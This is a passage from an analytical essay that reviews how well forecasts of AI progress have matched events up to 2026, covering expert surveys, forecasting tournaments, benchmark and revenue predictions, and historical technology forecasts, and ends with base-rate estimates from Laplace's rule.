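The researchers' forecasts no longer look accurate. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). The 2016 forecast for publishable theorems was therefore about forty years too late. The forecast of 2051 for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, now looks far too late as well. The forecast for laundry was too early by at least five years. A count of early and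 late dates can make such forecasts look accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel, even when some are enormous.

Another nine milestones that had not been reached by 2023 had a median date of 2026, so if the researchers were well calibrated, about half should be reached by the end of this year. Some will be hard to grade, such as the one that requires a song listeners can't tell from Taylor Swift's.

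The 2022 respondents did much worse on the nearer milestones. Alexander found nine that happened earlier than the respondents expected and none that happened on time or later. For eight of the nine, they had put the chance of such an early date below 10%. They also gave future dates for things that AI had already done, including the poker milestone. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

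Alexander's explanation is that people without a worked-out view pick a distance that sounds reasonable, such as six years for a problem of medium difficulty, whatever year it is. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. The 2016 answers may therefore have been accurate partly by luck. This explanation fits the easy and medium milestones well, but the 2022 respondents moved their dates for publishable theorems 29 years earlier and for the Putnam contest 24 years earlier, both clearly in the right direction. They forecast the hardest intellectual work better than the 2016 researchers did, though their dates were still too late.

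### Superforecasters and the mathematics olympiad

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. Three concerned AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another was about when an AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes.

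| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The four results aren't independent. Language models improved much faster than people expected after 2022, and that probably explains all four. If so, together they favour the experts by little more than a single question would, perhaps three or four to one. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1.

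Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

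Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This supports taking trends seriously over two or three years, but it is weak evidence about AI in particular, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

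Some evidence suggests that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus forecasts beat a simple statistical rule both overall and on the AI questions, but their advantage on the AI questions was only about 70% as large. The AI questions in this sample may just have been harder.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026 and 2030

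The LEAP panel began forecasting in 2025, when the surprises of 2022 and 2023 were already well known. Its experts still predicted slower progress than occurred on most of the technical questions that have been resolved so far.

| Question | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
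| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd, who is on the panel and was more optimistic than most of its members, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Todd says one of his mistakes was not realising that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who extend low scores in a straight line will therefore expect middling scores much too late.

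The programming result is less solid than it looks because the test has only 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. A commenter pointed out that this meant five problems. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different ones. The forecast for 2030 was clearly too low, but three lucky solutions can raise a score on this test by 20 percentage points.

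On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave panellists a baseline time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success and asked them to forecast the longest horizon by the end of the year. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours, almost exactly what the old trend predicts. With a doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours grows to about 3.5 hours by 31 December. With a doubling every four months, the rate METR had reported in January, it grows to 6.4 hours. The superforecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their median does not reflect the recent acceleration.

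On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR gave a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR's 50% horizon has since grown to about a working week. If the 80% horizon is still about a tenth of that, it is near four hours and has passed both medians. The exact margin means little, because ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be off by much more, and METR also changed its tasks in November. This question is precise enough to show that the panel expected slow growth, but not to fairly rank a forecast of 3.4 hours against one of 4.

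### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP panellists whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. That still implies an earlier date than the median of 2054 in the December 2024 survey of researchers.

AI solved two of the six open problems in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI set its agents to work on all six on 1 September. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in around 88 hours, and a computer check of the proof took another 17. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines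 of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

The 2027 forecast will probably get an excellent score even though AI had solved two problems more than a year before the deadline. The question counts a solution only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, reports it. The institute accepts a solution only after it has been published for two years and mathematicians generally agree that it is right, so solutions published in late 2026 can be accepted in late 2028 at the earliest. If the answer for 2027 is "no", the experts' 10% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.01. If the answer for 2030 is "yes", their 20% forecast will score 0.64.

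The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed the rule, and he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that it let him put 2027 at 2%, while he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Other panellists who gave low figures for 2030 may also have been forecasting the institute's procedures as much as AI progress, so their 20% isn't a reliable measure of what they thought AI could do.

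Their written reasons are easier to judge. Sceptics pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and several argued that language models could recombine known techniques but not produce the new ideas these problems needed. One panellist with a background in mathematics thought AI's new results would have been very easy for top mathematicians. Optimists correctly replied that mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check it, and that AI had made the historical record a poor guide.

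Many of the optimists also relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that people would see the solution within a year or a year and a half. He was nearly right about the date, but the solution came from a competitor, OpenAI, two months after the longer period ended in July 2026. Dismissing such statements as corporate publicity is a sensible general rule, but the panellists who did so here made less accurate forecasts.

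Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a much smaller forecast with 17 participants, had a median of December 2035. It requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof might not count because Alpöge worked on it with the model, so OpenAI's solution is more likely to qualify.

### A forecast revised after seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record at the time was under five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her forecast a little in case the recent, faster trend continued.

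In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, half of what Cotra had forecast for December. The model had also solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure by December would be over 100 hours.

By November, METR measured a time horizon of about 40 hours for the best models on its new tasks. Cotra's January median was too low, but the result is close to the top of her central range, where results should often fall even for a well-calibrated forecaster. Her March guess looks too high by a factor of two or more, although the tasks have changed and METR may report another model before the year ends. She seems to have overcorrected after one striking result, as her original range was the better forecast.

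Her other January forecasts, published in Planned Obsolescence, had mixed results. She listed five tasks that she thought AI probably still couldn't do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's agents appear to have done that by September.

### AI 2027 at 65 to 90% of its pace

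The *AI 2027* scenario contains dozens of dated numbers, so its authors could grade it like a set of forecasts. For each quantity, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If a benchmark score rises by a certain amount in 10 months in the scenario but takes 20 months in reality, the pace is 50%.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90% in August.

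The predictions in the average had very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI's contribution to research was behind schedule in February, although METR's November estimate for Anthropic put it five months ahead.

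The score also depends on how the predictions are graded. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in the authors' corrected model, but at 66% of the pace on their original published graph, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February figure from about 65% to 75%. The authors graded their own work, but they gave their famous scenario an unflattering score and published the individual results.

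A pace below 100% of the scenario's still implies an early date for superintelligence. When the scenario was published in April 2025, it placed superintelligence about 33 months away, at the end of 2027. At a constant 70% of that pace, superintelligence would arrive around March 2029, and at 90% in spring 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo warn that companies won't be able to keep adding computing power and staff at the same rate, which would delay it further. A bigger difficulty is that they have graded only the ordinary period before the rapid takeoff, which the scenario places in 2027. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 is only weak evidence that the takeoff will happen.

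Naam would give the scenario a far lower grade, based on his estimates for work inside OpenAI and Google. The authors' grade for time horizons depends on METR's tasks, so it would not show whether AI performs differently on real work.

### Predictions that came too early

Several heads of AI companies overestimated the progress that expert panels had underestimated. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three forecasts for 2025 that failed. Elon Musk said that AI would become smarter than humans, Sam Altman that autonomous AI would enter the workforce, and Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of all code by the end of the year.

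*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, counts these three as misses, along with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't measure whether software can read scans better than people, which is what he predicted.

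Only one of the site's five settled forecasts came true. In that one, Yudkowsky bet the AI researcher Paul Christiano that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, though people can bet on an event they think unlikely if the odds are good. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, and people who make loud predictions tend to name early dates, so its 20% success rate may not be typical of AI forecasts.

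Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. He thinks that anyone who had taken what they promised within six months and expected it within six to eighteen months would have done quite well. The two verdicts are compatible, because a yes-or-no test counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, even though the timing error is small. Musk's forecast is harder to excuse as merely late, because a year after his deadline AI surpasses nearly everyone at mathematics but still does badly at judging research and at much physical work.

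### Test scores, revenue and the economy

Forecasters' most consistent error has been to underestimate AI companies' revenue. In December 2024 Cotra predicted that the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion in a year. It reached $30.5 billion, though the starting figure may have been too low. According to Todd, LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* had its leading company earning $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

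Errors in benchmark forecasts depended more on who was forecasting and when. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of a public survey with 413 entrants. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Cotra forecast the same questions and overestimated nearly every score. These forecasters followed AI closely and were predicting only a year ahead. The tournament's participants and most of the LEAP panel had broader backgrounds, and many of their questions ran for several years, so a mistake about the rate of progress had more time to grow.

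Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. They deserve limited credit, since a forecast of no visible change is easy to make and usually correct. They could be right about this despite their errors about AI companies' revenue, because that revenue is small relative to the whole economy. Revenue of $100 billion a year would be about a third of one per cent of an economy the size of America's, so it could grow several times faster than expected without showing up in national statistics.

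Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores in 2025 did not necessarily underestimate its effect on jobs. The number of radiologists, for example, grew during years when computers were rapidly getting better at reading medical images.

### From short-range scores to 2050

A scored forecast can help to decide between two long-range views only if people who hold those views expected different results, and often they didn't. In the survey for 2025, entrants who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for HLMI was 2030. Their accuracy supports later dates equally well, because the people who gave those dates were about right too, but the project notes that a naive reader would conclude that HLMI is on track for 2030.

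The tournament's organisers looked for a similar link over a longer period by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero. This leaves open whether a good record on AI questions in particular would be informative, because most of the questions had nothing to do with AI and the estimates concerned catastrophe rather than dates for AI.

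Small errors in a growth rate also have larger effects over longer forecasts. Someone who expected time horizons to double every seven months when they were doubling every 3.6 would be wrong by a factor of about two after eight months and around 270 after five years. Good results over one year therefore can't rule out an error that would make a forecast for 2050 badly wrong in either direction.

The repeated underestimates are still a reason to distrust late dates from the same forecasters. LEAP's experts expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it passed that score at least four years early. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050. If the same error affects both forecasts, AGI should arrive sooner than they expect. However, AI has outpaced forecasts most in mathematics and programming, where work can often be checked quickly, and AGI as LEAP defines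 it must also do work that can't be.

The inference is weaker still for HLMI, because its date depends on whichever task takes longest. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove publishable theorems 45 years after it learned to fold laundry, but AI now proves such theorems while people still fold laundry.

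## How forecasts of other technologies have fared

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, and most of the AI forecasts whose dates have passed looked only a few years ahead. People have made dated forecasts of other technologies decades ahead since the nineteenth century, and researchers have checked well over a thousand of their predictions. The share that came true ranges from 14% to 76% across studies, partly because the researchers judged accuracy differently.

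*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) covers the oldest predictions, comparing what Americans of that period expected with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical experts did little better than other people. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is a bad sign for forecasts of transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the economy.

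### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which became the best-known work of professional futurism. It listed a hundred innovations "very likely" before the end of the century. Eight judges rated each forecast for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), using a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

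The judges found about 45 of the hundred forecasts to be right. They gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this to forecasters having a trend to follow, since people could already see in 1967 that computers were getting cheaper and more powerful.

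Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, but only 45% were right. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) considers whether they might have meant something weaker. However, their book also has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favour, so they must have given the main list better odds than that, or a probability of more than 83%.

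Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judges the same result more kindly. He considers it useful to be right about nearly half of a list of interesting predictions made 33 years ahead, even if the forecasters were far too confident. That seems fair, and it suggests taking futurists' ideas more seriously than their confidence.

### Method and horizon

The US Defense Department hired a consultancy, the Tauri Group, to find out which kinds of technology forecast to trust. The group checked about 300 forecasts and recorded nine attributes of each, such as the type of technology and where the forecast was made. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, report that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more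 accurate than those made with qualitative ones, and accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of longer ones. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late.

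Expert forecasts had the largest share of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods predicted dates more accurately. If this holds for AI, a survey of researchers is better evidence that HLMI will eventually arrive than that it will arrive in 2047.

Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group then enlarged the sample for the Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), she drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents for her 2012 report and verified 1,055 of them. Six of eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess, and numerical trends again did best. Mullins also tried and failed to build a model that would predict which forecasts succeed.

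*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a later study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, is closer to the problem of dating a singularity because it covers only forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents about technology, population, energy and the economy. By the same 30% rule, 152 of them (35%) succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

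| Method | Forecasts verified | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND study published in 1964, so their poor result reflects that study as much as experts in general. The success rate for quantitative trends also varied between reports, from 20% in a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% in a NASA report on space.

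This time the success rate barely varied with horizon: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. One reason may be that the 30% rule allows larger errors at longer horizons. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000 counted as successes if they were no more than ten years early or late, and 37.5% of those that Mullins could verify succeeded. A forecast of 2050 made today would succeed if the event happened between 2043 and 2057.

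### Scoring with hindsight

Kott and Perconti's own result, 76%, is the highest of these studies, and their scoring was the most generous. They collected 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions. A prediction counted as true if, anywhere in the world, a prototype had passed its tests, a company was selling the product or someone was using it experimentally. The judges did not penalize predictions if the technology arrived early, and they gave partial credit to partly correct ones.

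The figure rises to 81% if predictions that were at least half right count as successes, and to 89% if it is enough for researchers to still be making progress in the predicted direction. By that last standard, a forecast of fusion power would have counted as a success in every decade since the 1950s. Kott and Perconti made the test harder in one respect by treating "possible, if research goes well" as a flat prediction. But they didn't count the important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict, which they admit is a serious gap.

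The comparison between kinds of technology is more informative than the overall score, because the same judges applied the same rules to both. Predictions about sensing, computing and communication scored 87% on average, compared with 65% for predictions about weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright had found the same pattern. It gives more reason to trust forecasts of software than forecasts of HLMI, which also has to do physical work.

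Knowing what happened also changes how a judge reads a vague prediction. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Today it reads like a prediction of the internet, but "wide access" could mean thousands of people or billions, and the forecast comes true in a different decade for each. Another 1964 forecast was of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and a judge in 2000 might have counted a chess computer as one.

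A hit rate also means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were. Karnofsky commissioned a study of predictions that three science-fiction writers had made in their non-fiction at least 30 years earlier. Isaac Asimov was right 44% of the time, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. These figures exclude ambiguous cases, and counting those as misses lowers the rates to 35%, 40% and 28%. Heinlein's successes included the prediction that nobody would invent time travel, but he was right on just one of his 17 difficult predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's comparison of forecasters, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

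Luu found that accurate forecasters knew their subject deeply, whereas Wise found that expertise hardly helped. Wise's evidence is probably better, because Luu picked the accurate forecasters from memory. Muehlhauser concludes that we can learn little from past forecasts, since most are vague, few state a probability, and nobody knows how often a sensible guess would have succeeded. He is also unconvinced by the random guesses that the Tauri Group used for comparison. The best-supported finding is that forecasts based on measured trends do better, because it appeared in several samples and researchers have tested it separately with prices.

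### Extrapolating costs

Testing price forecasts requires much less judgment, because a price has a definite value each year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what came next.

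They tested six formulas. The general form of Moore's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, says that it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. If *x* is everything produced so far, and *B* and *w* are constants, then:

cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws perform similarly because total production usually grows exponentially. If total production *x* grows in proportion to e^(*gt*), then under Wright's law cost falls in proportion to e^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether technologies improve with time or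 with effort. The difference matters for AI, because if effort drives progress, a fall in investment would slow it.

Nordhaus's formula, which combined the two laws, did worst. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts had large errors because its extra flexibility let it fit random variation in the data. Von Foerster's population curve also fitted the past closely, and a good fit is equally weak evidence for any curve that reaches a singularity.

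Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors grow. They treated each year's change in price as a steady trend plus a random shock, and assumed that the shocks accumulate. If *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend and *τ* the number of years ahead, then:

average squared error is roughly proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*

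The first term comes from new shocks and the second from errors in measuring the trend. With five years of data, the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one (on a logarithmic scale). A forecast that usually misses by 10% after a year would miss by a factor of about 2.4 after twenty. If the price is falling by 10% a year, an error of that size shifts the date when the price reaches a given level by about eight years. With sixteen years of data, the date shifts by about six years.

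More than 6,000 hindcasts matched this pattern well. This is encouraging for anyone who extrapolates the price of computing, but Farmer and Lafond tested only technologies that had clearly improved. They began with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start of the nuclear age couldn't have known to drop it, and for several decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

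### Solar power

Solar panels and nuclear power stations came into use at about the same time. In 1956 a solar panel cost $256 per watt of capacity, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents per watt, about 1/2,330 of the 1956 price after adjusting for inflation. The price had dropped by roughly 10% a year since 1980.

Official forecasts underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had around 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. In its scenarios, the agency repeatedly assumed that yearly installations would level off, but installations kept growing.

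Simple extrapolation did better. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. Industrial systems usually cost about two-thirds as much, so the equivalent forecast for them is 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. New large solar farms averaged nearly 6 cents in 2020, somewhat above the central forecast but well within the range. For 2030, Nagy and colleagues forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Even for a technology with decades of steady data, the top of the range about twenty years ahead is nearly thirty times the bottom.

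### Fusion power

Fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades. In 1960 Clarke imagined factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century. No fusion plant sells electricity today.

The expected date for fusion power has slipped by about a year every year. When governments agreed in 2006 to build ITER, a large experimental fusion reactor in France, they expected to switch it on ten years later, in 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed to begin research operation in 2034, again ten years away.

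Fusion also had a good trend line. Physicists track progress by multiplying a plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. The product rose about 10,000-fold in thirty years, faster than many computing trends, and only about another sixfold increase was needed to reach the level of a power plant. But each step required a much larger and more expensive machine, and progress slowed. In 2022 an American laboratory reached a milestone by getting 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

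Some of the missed dates depended on funding that never came. A 1976 American government plan for fusion power gave different dates for different budgets, with a demonstration plant by 1990 under the largest and no plant at all under the smallest. Spending later fell below the smallest budget, so the plan was not exactly wrong, but anyone who remembered only the 1990 date was mistaken about what it had forecast.

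### Self-driving cars

In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi fleets by 2021, and other carmakers named similar dates. Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year, but that did not happen.

In October 2020 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began selling the public rides with nobody in the driver's seat, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where the roads are wide and the weather is dry. Waymo expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities over the next few years. It sold about 10,000 rides a week in mid-2023 and 250,000 by April 2025.

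Whether self-driving cars came late therefore depends on what was forecast. They arrived a year before Ford's date by Kott and Perconti's rule, which requires only one working example anywhere. A forecast that they would replace most drivers by 2021 was wrong by an unknown number of years, since they still haven't. Much of the delay came from rare events, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, because a car that handles 99% of situations still needs a driver for the rest.

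### Which of them AI resembles

The table compares the three cases with two of the events that AI forecasters try to date.

| Forecast | Usual horizon | Clear finish line? | Measurable progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 10–20 years | Yes, a price or a capacity | Yes, yearly prices |
| Fusion power | 20–50 years | Yes, a plant that sells electricity | Yes for the plasma, less so for a whole plant |
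| Self-driving cars | 2–5 years | No, could mean one suburb or every road | Partly, from rides and accidents |
| HLMI | 15–40 years | Only in principle, since nobody can list every task | Partly, from benchmarks and task lengths |
| Intelligence explosion | 1–50 years | No | Hardly |

Forecasts of the inputs to AI look most like forecasts of solar power. Like solar power, computing has a long price record, and companies can sell each improvement to fund the next. In both fields, experts have wrongly expected growth to level off. Armstrong and Sotala called this kind of steady work "grind", and cost curves are the best evidence that people can forecast it.

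Self-driving cars are the better guide to HLMI, because HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last few tasks. A forecast based on average progress across tasks will be too early, as the carmakers' forecasts were. The comparison would suggest a shorter delay under a definition that required only most economically valuable work. Machines could meet that definition before they mastered the hardest tasks, much as companies can sell self-driving rides in the easier cities first.

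An intelligence explosion has more in common with fusion. Nobody has produced one, and both depend on crossing a threshold. A fusion plant must produce more energy than it consumes, and AI research must have high enough returns for each improvement to speed up the next. Fusion researchers know how far below their threshold they are, whereas published estimates of the returns to AI research fall on both sides of the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Funding also differs, because AI companies already earn large revenues and fusion companies had to wait for the final step to earn them. A shortage of funds delayed fusion for decades but has not so far delayed AI.

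None of the three comparisons gives a date. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecasts of AGI itself have been resolved, so forecasters' calibration can't be checked against them, and other technologies are only a partial substitute.

### Base rates and Laplace's rule

Another way to use history is to ignore the details of the technology and ask how often people succeed at things like this. The simplest version relies on a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. Suppose an event has some fixed but unknown chance of happening each year, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After *n* years without the event, its chance of happening in the next year is:

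1/(*n* + 2)

AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a chance of 1/72 for the next year, or 1.4%, and a chance of 71/72 that the year passes without it. For the year after that the chance of no AGI is 72/73, and so on to 94/95 for 2050. In the product of these 24 fractions nearly everything cancels:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 94/95 = 71/95 ≈ 75%

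That leaves a 25% chance of AGI by 2050.

This calculation is weakest at the start. With *n* at zero, the rule gives researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which was unreasonable even in 1956. If the first-year chance is 1/*N* instead, the chance after *n* years of failure is 1/(*n* + *N*), and the fractions cancel in the same way.

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
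|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

The starting date also matters, but much less when the first-year chance is low. Counting from 2012, when deep neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, raises Laplace's figure from 25% to 62%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the same change raises the result only from 6% to 7%, because seventy years of failure lower the forecast much less for someone who expected to wait centuries than for someone who expected success at once.

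Tom Davidson published a fuller version for Open Philanthropy in 2021. He based the chance of success in the first year on other cases, including ambitious research goals, technologies that transformed society and famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on about 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. With time measured in calendar years, the 1 in 300 figure gave about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

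Davidson also questioned whether each year should count as one attempt at building AGI. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, and they have vastly more computing power, so a recent year should count as more than one attempt. In one version, he counted each 1% increase in the total research ever done as one attempt. If that total grows by 10% a year, each year contains nearly ten attempts, each with a smaller chance of success. Combining several versions, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

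The calculation leaves out everything people know about AI. It would give the same answer for 2026 if the best programs could still only play draughts. This omission can lead to poor forecasts, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 166 years, so Laplace's rule gave it a 1 in 168 chance, or 0.6%, of being proved the next year. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced the computer-checked proof that Williams reported. Someone who had watched AI's progress in mathematics had good reason to put the chance higher.

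Davidson deliberately left such evidence out, since he meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust. The adjustment can be large. Suppose AI as capable as today's is ten times as likely to exist by now if AGI is coming by 2050 as it would be otherwise. A starting estimate of 6% then becomes 39%, and one of 25% becomes 77%. Nobody can measure this ratio, and forecasters who disagree about AGI mostly disagree about its size. The base rate is still a useful check, because someone who starts at 6% and claims 95% by 2050 must think the ratio is about 300.

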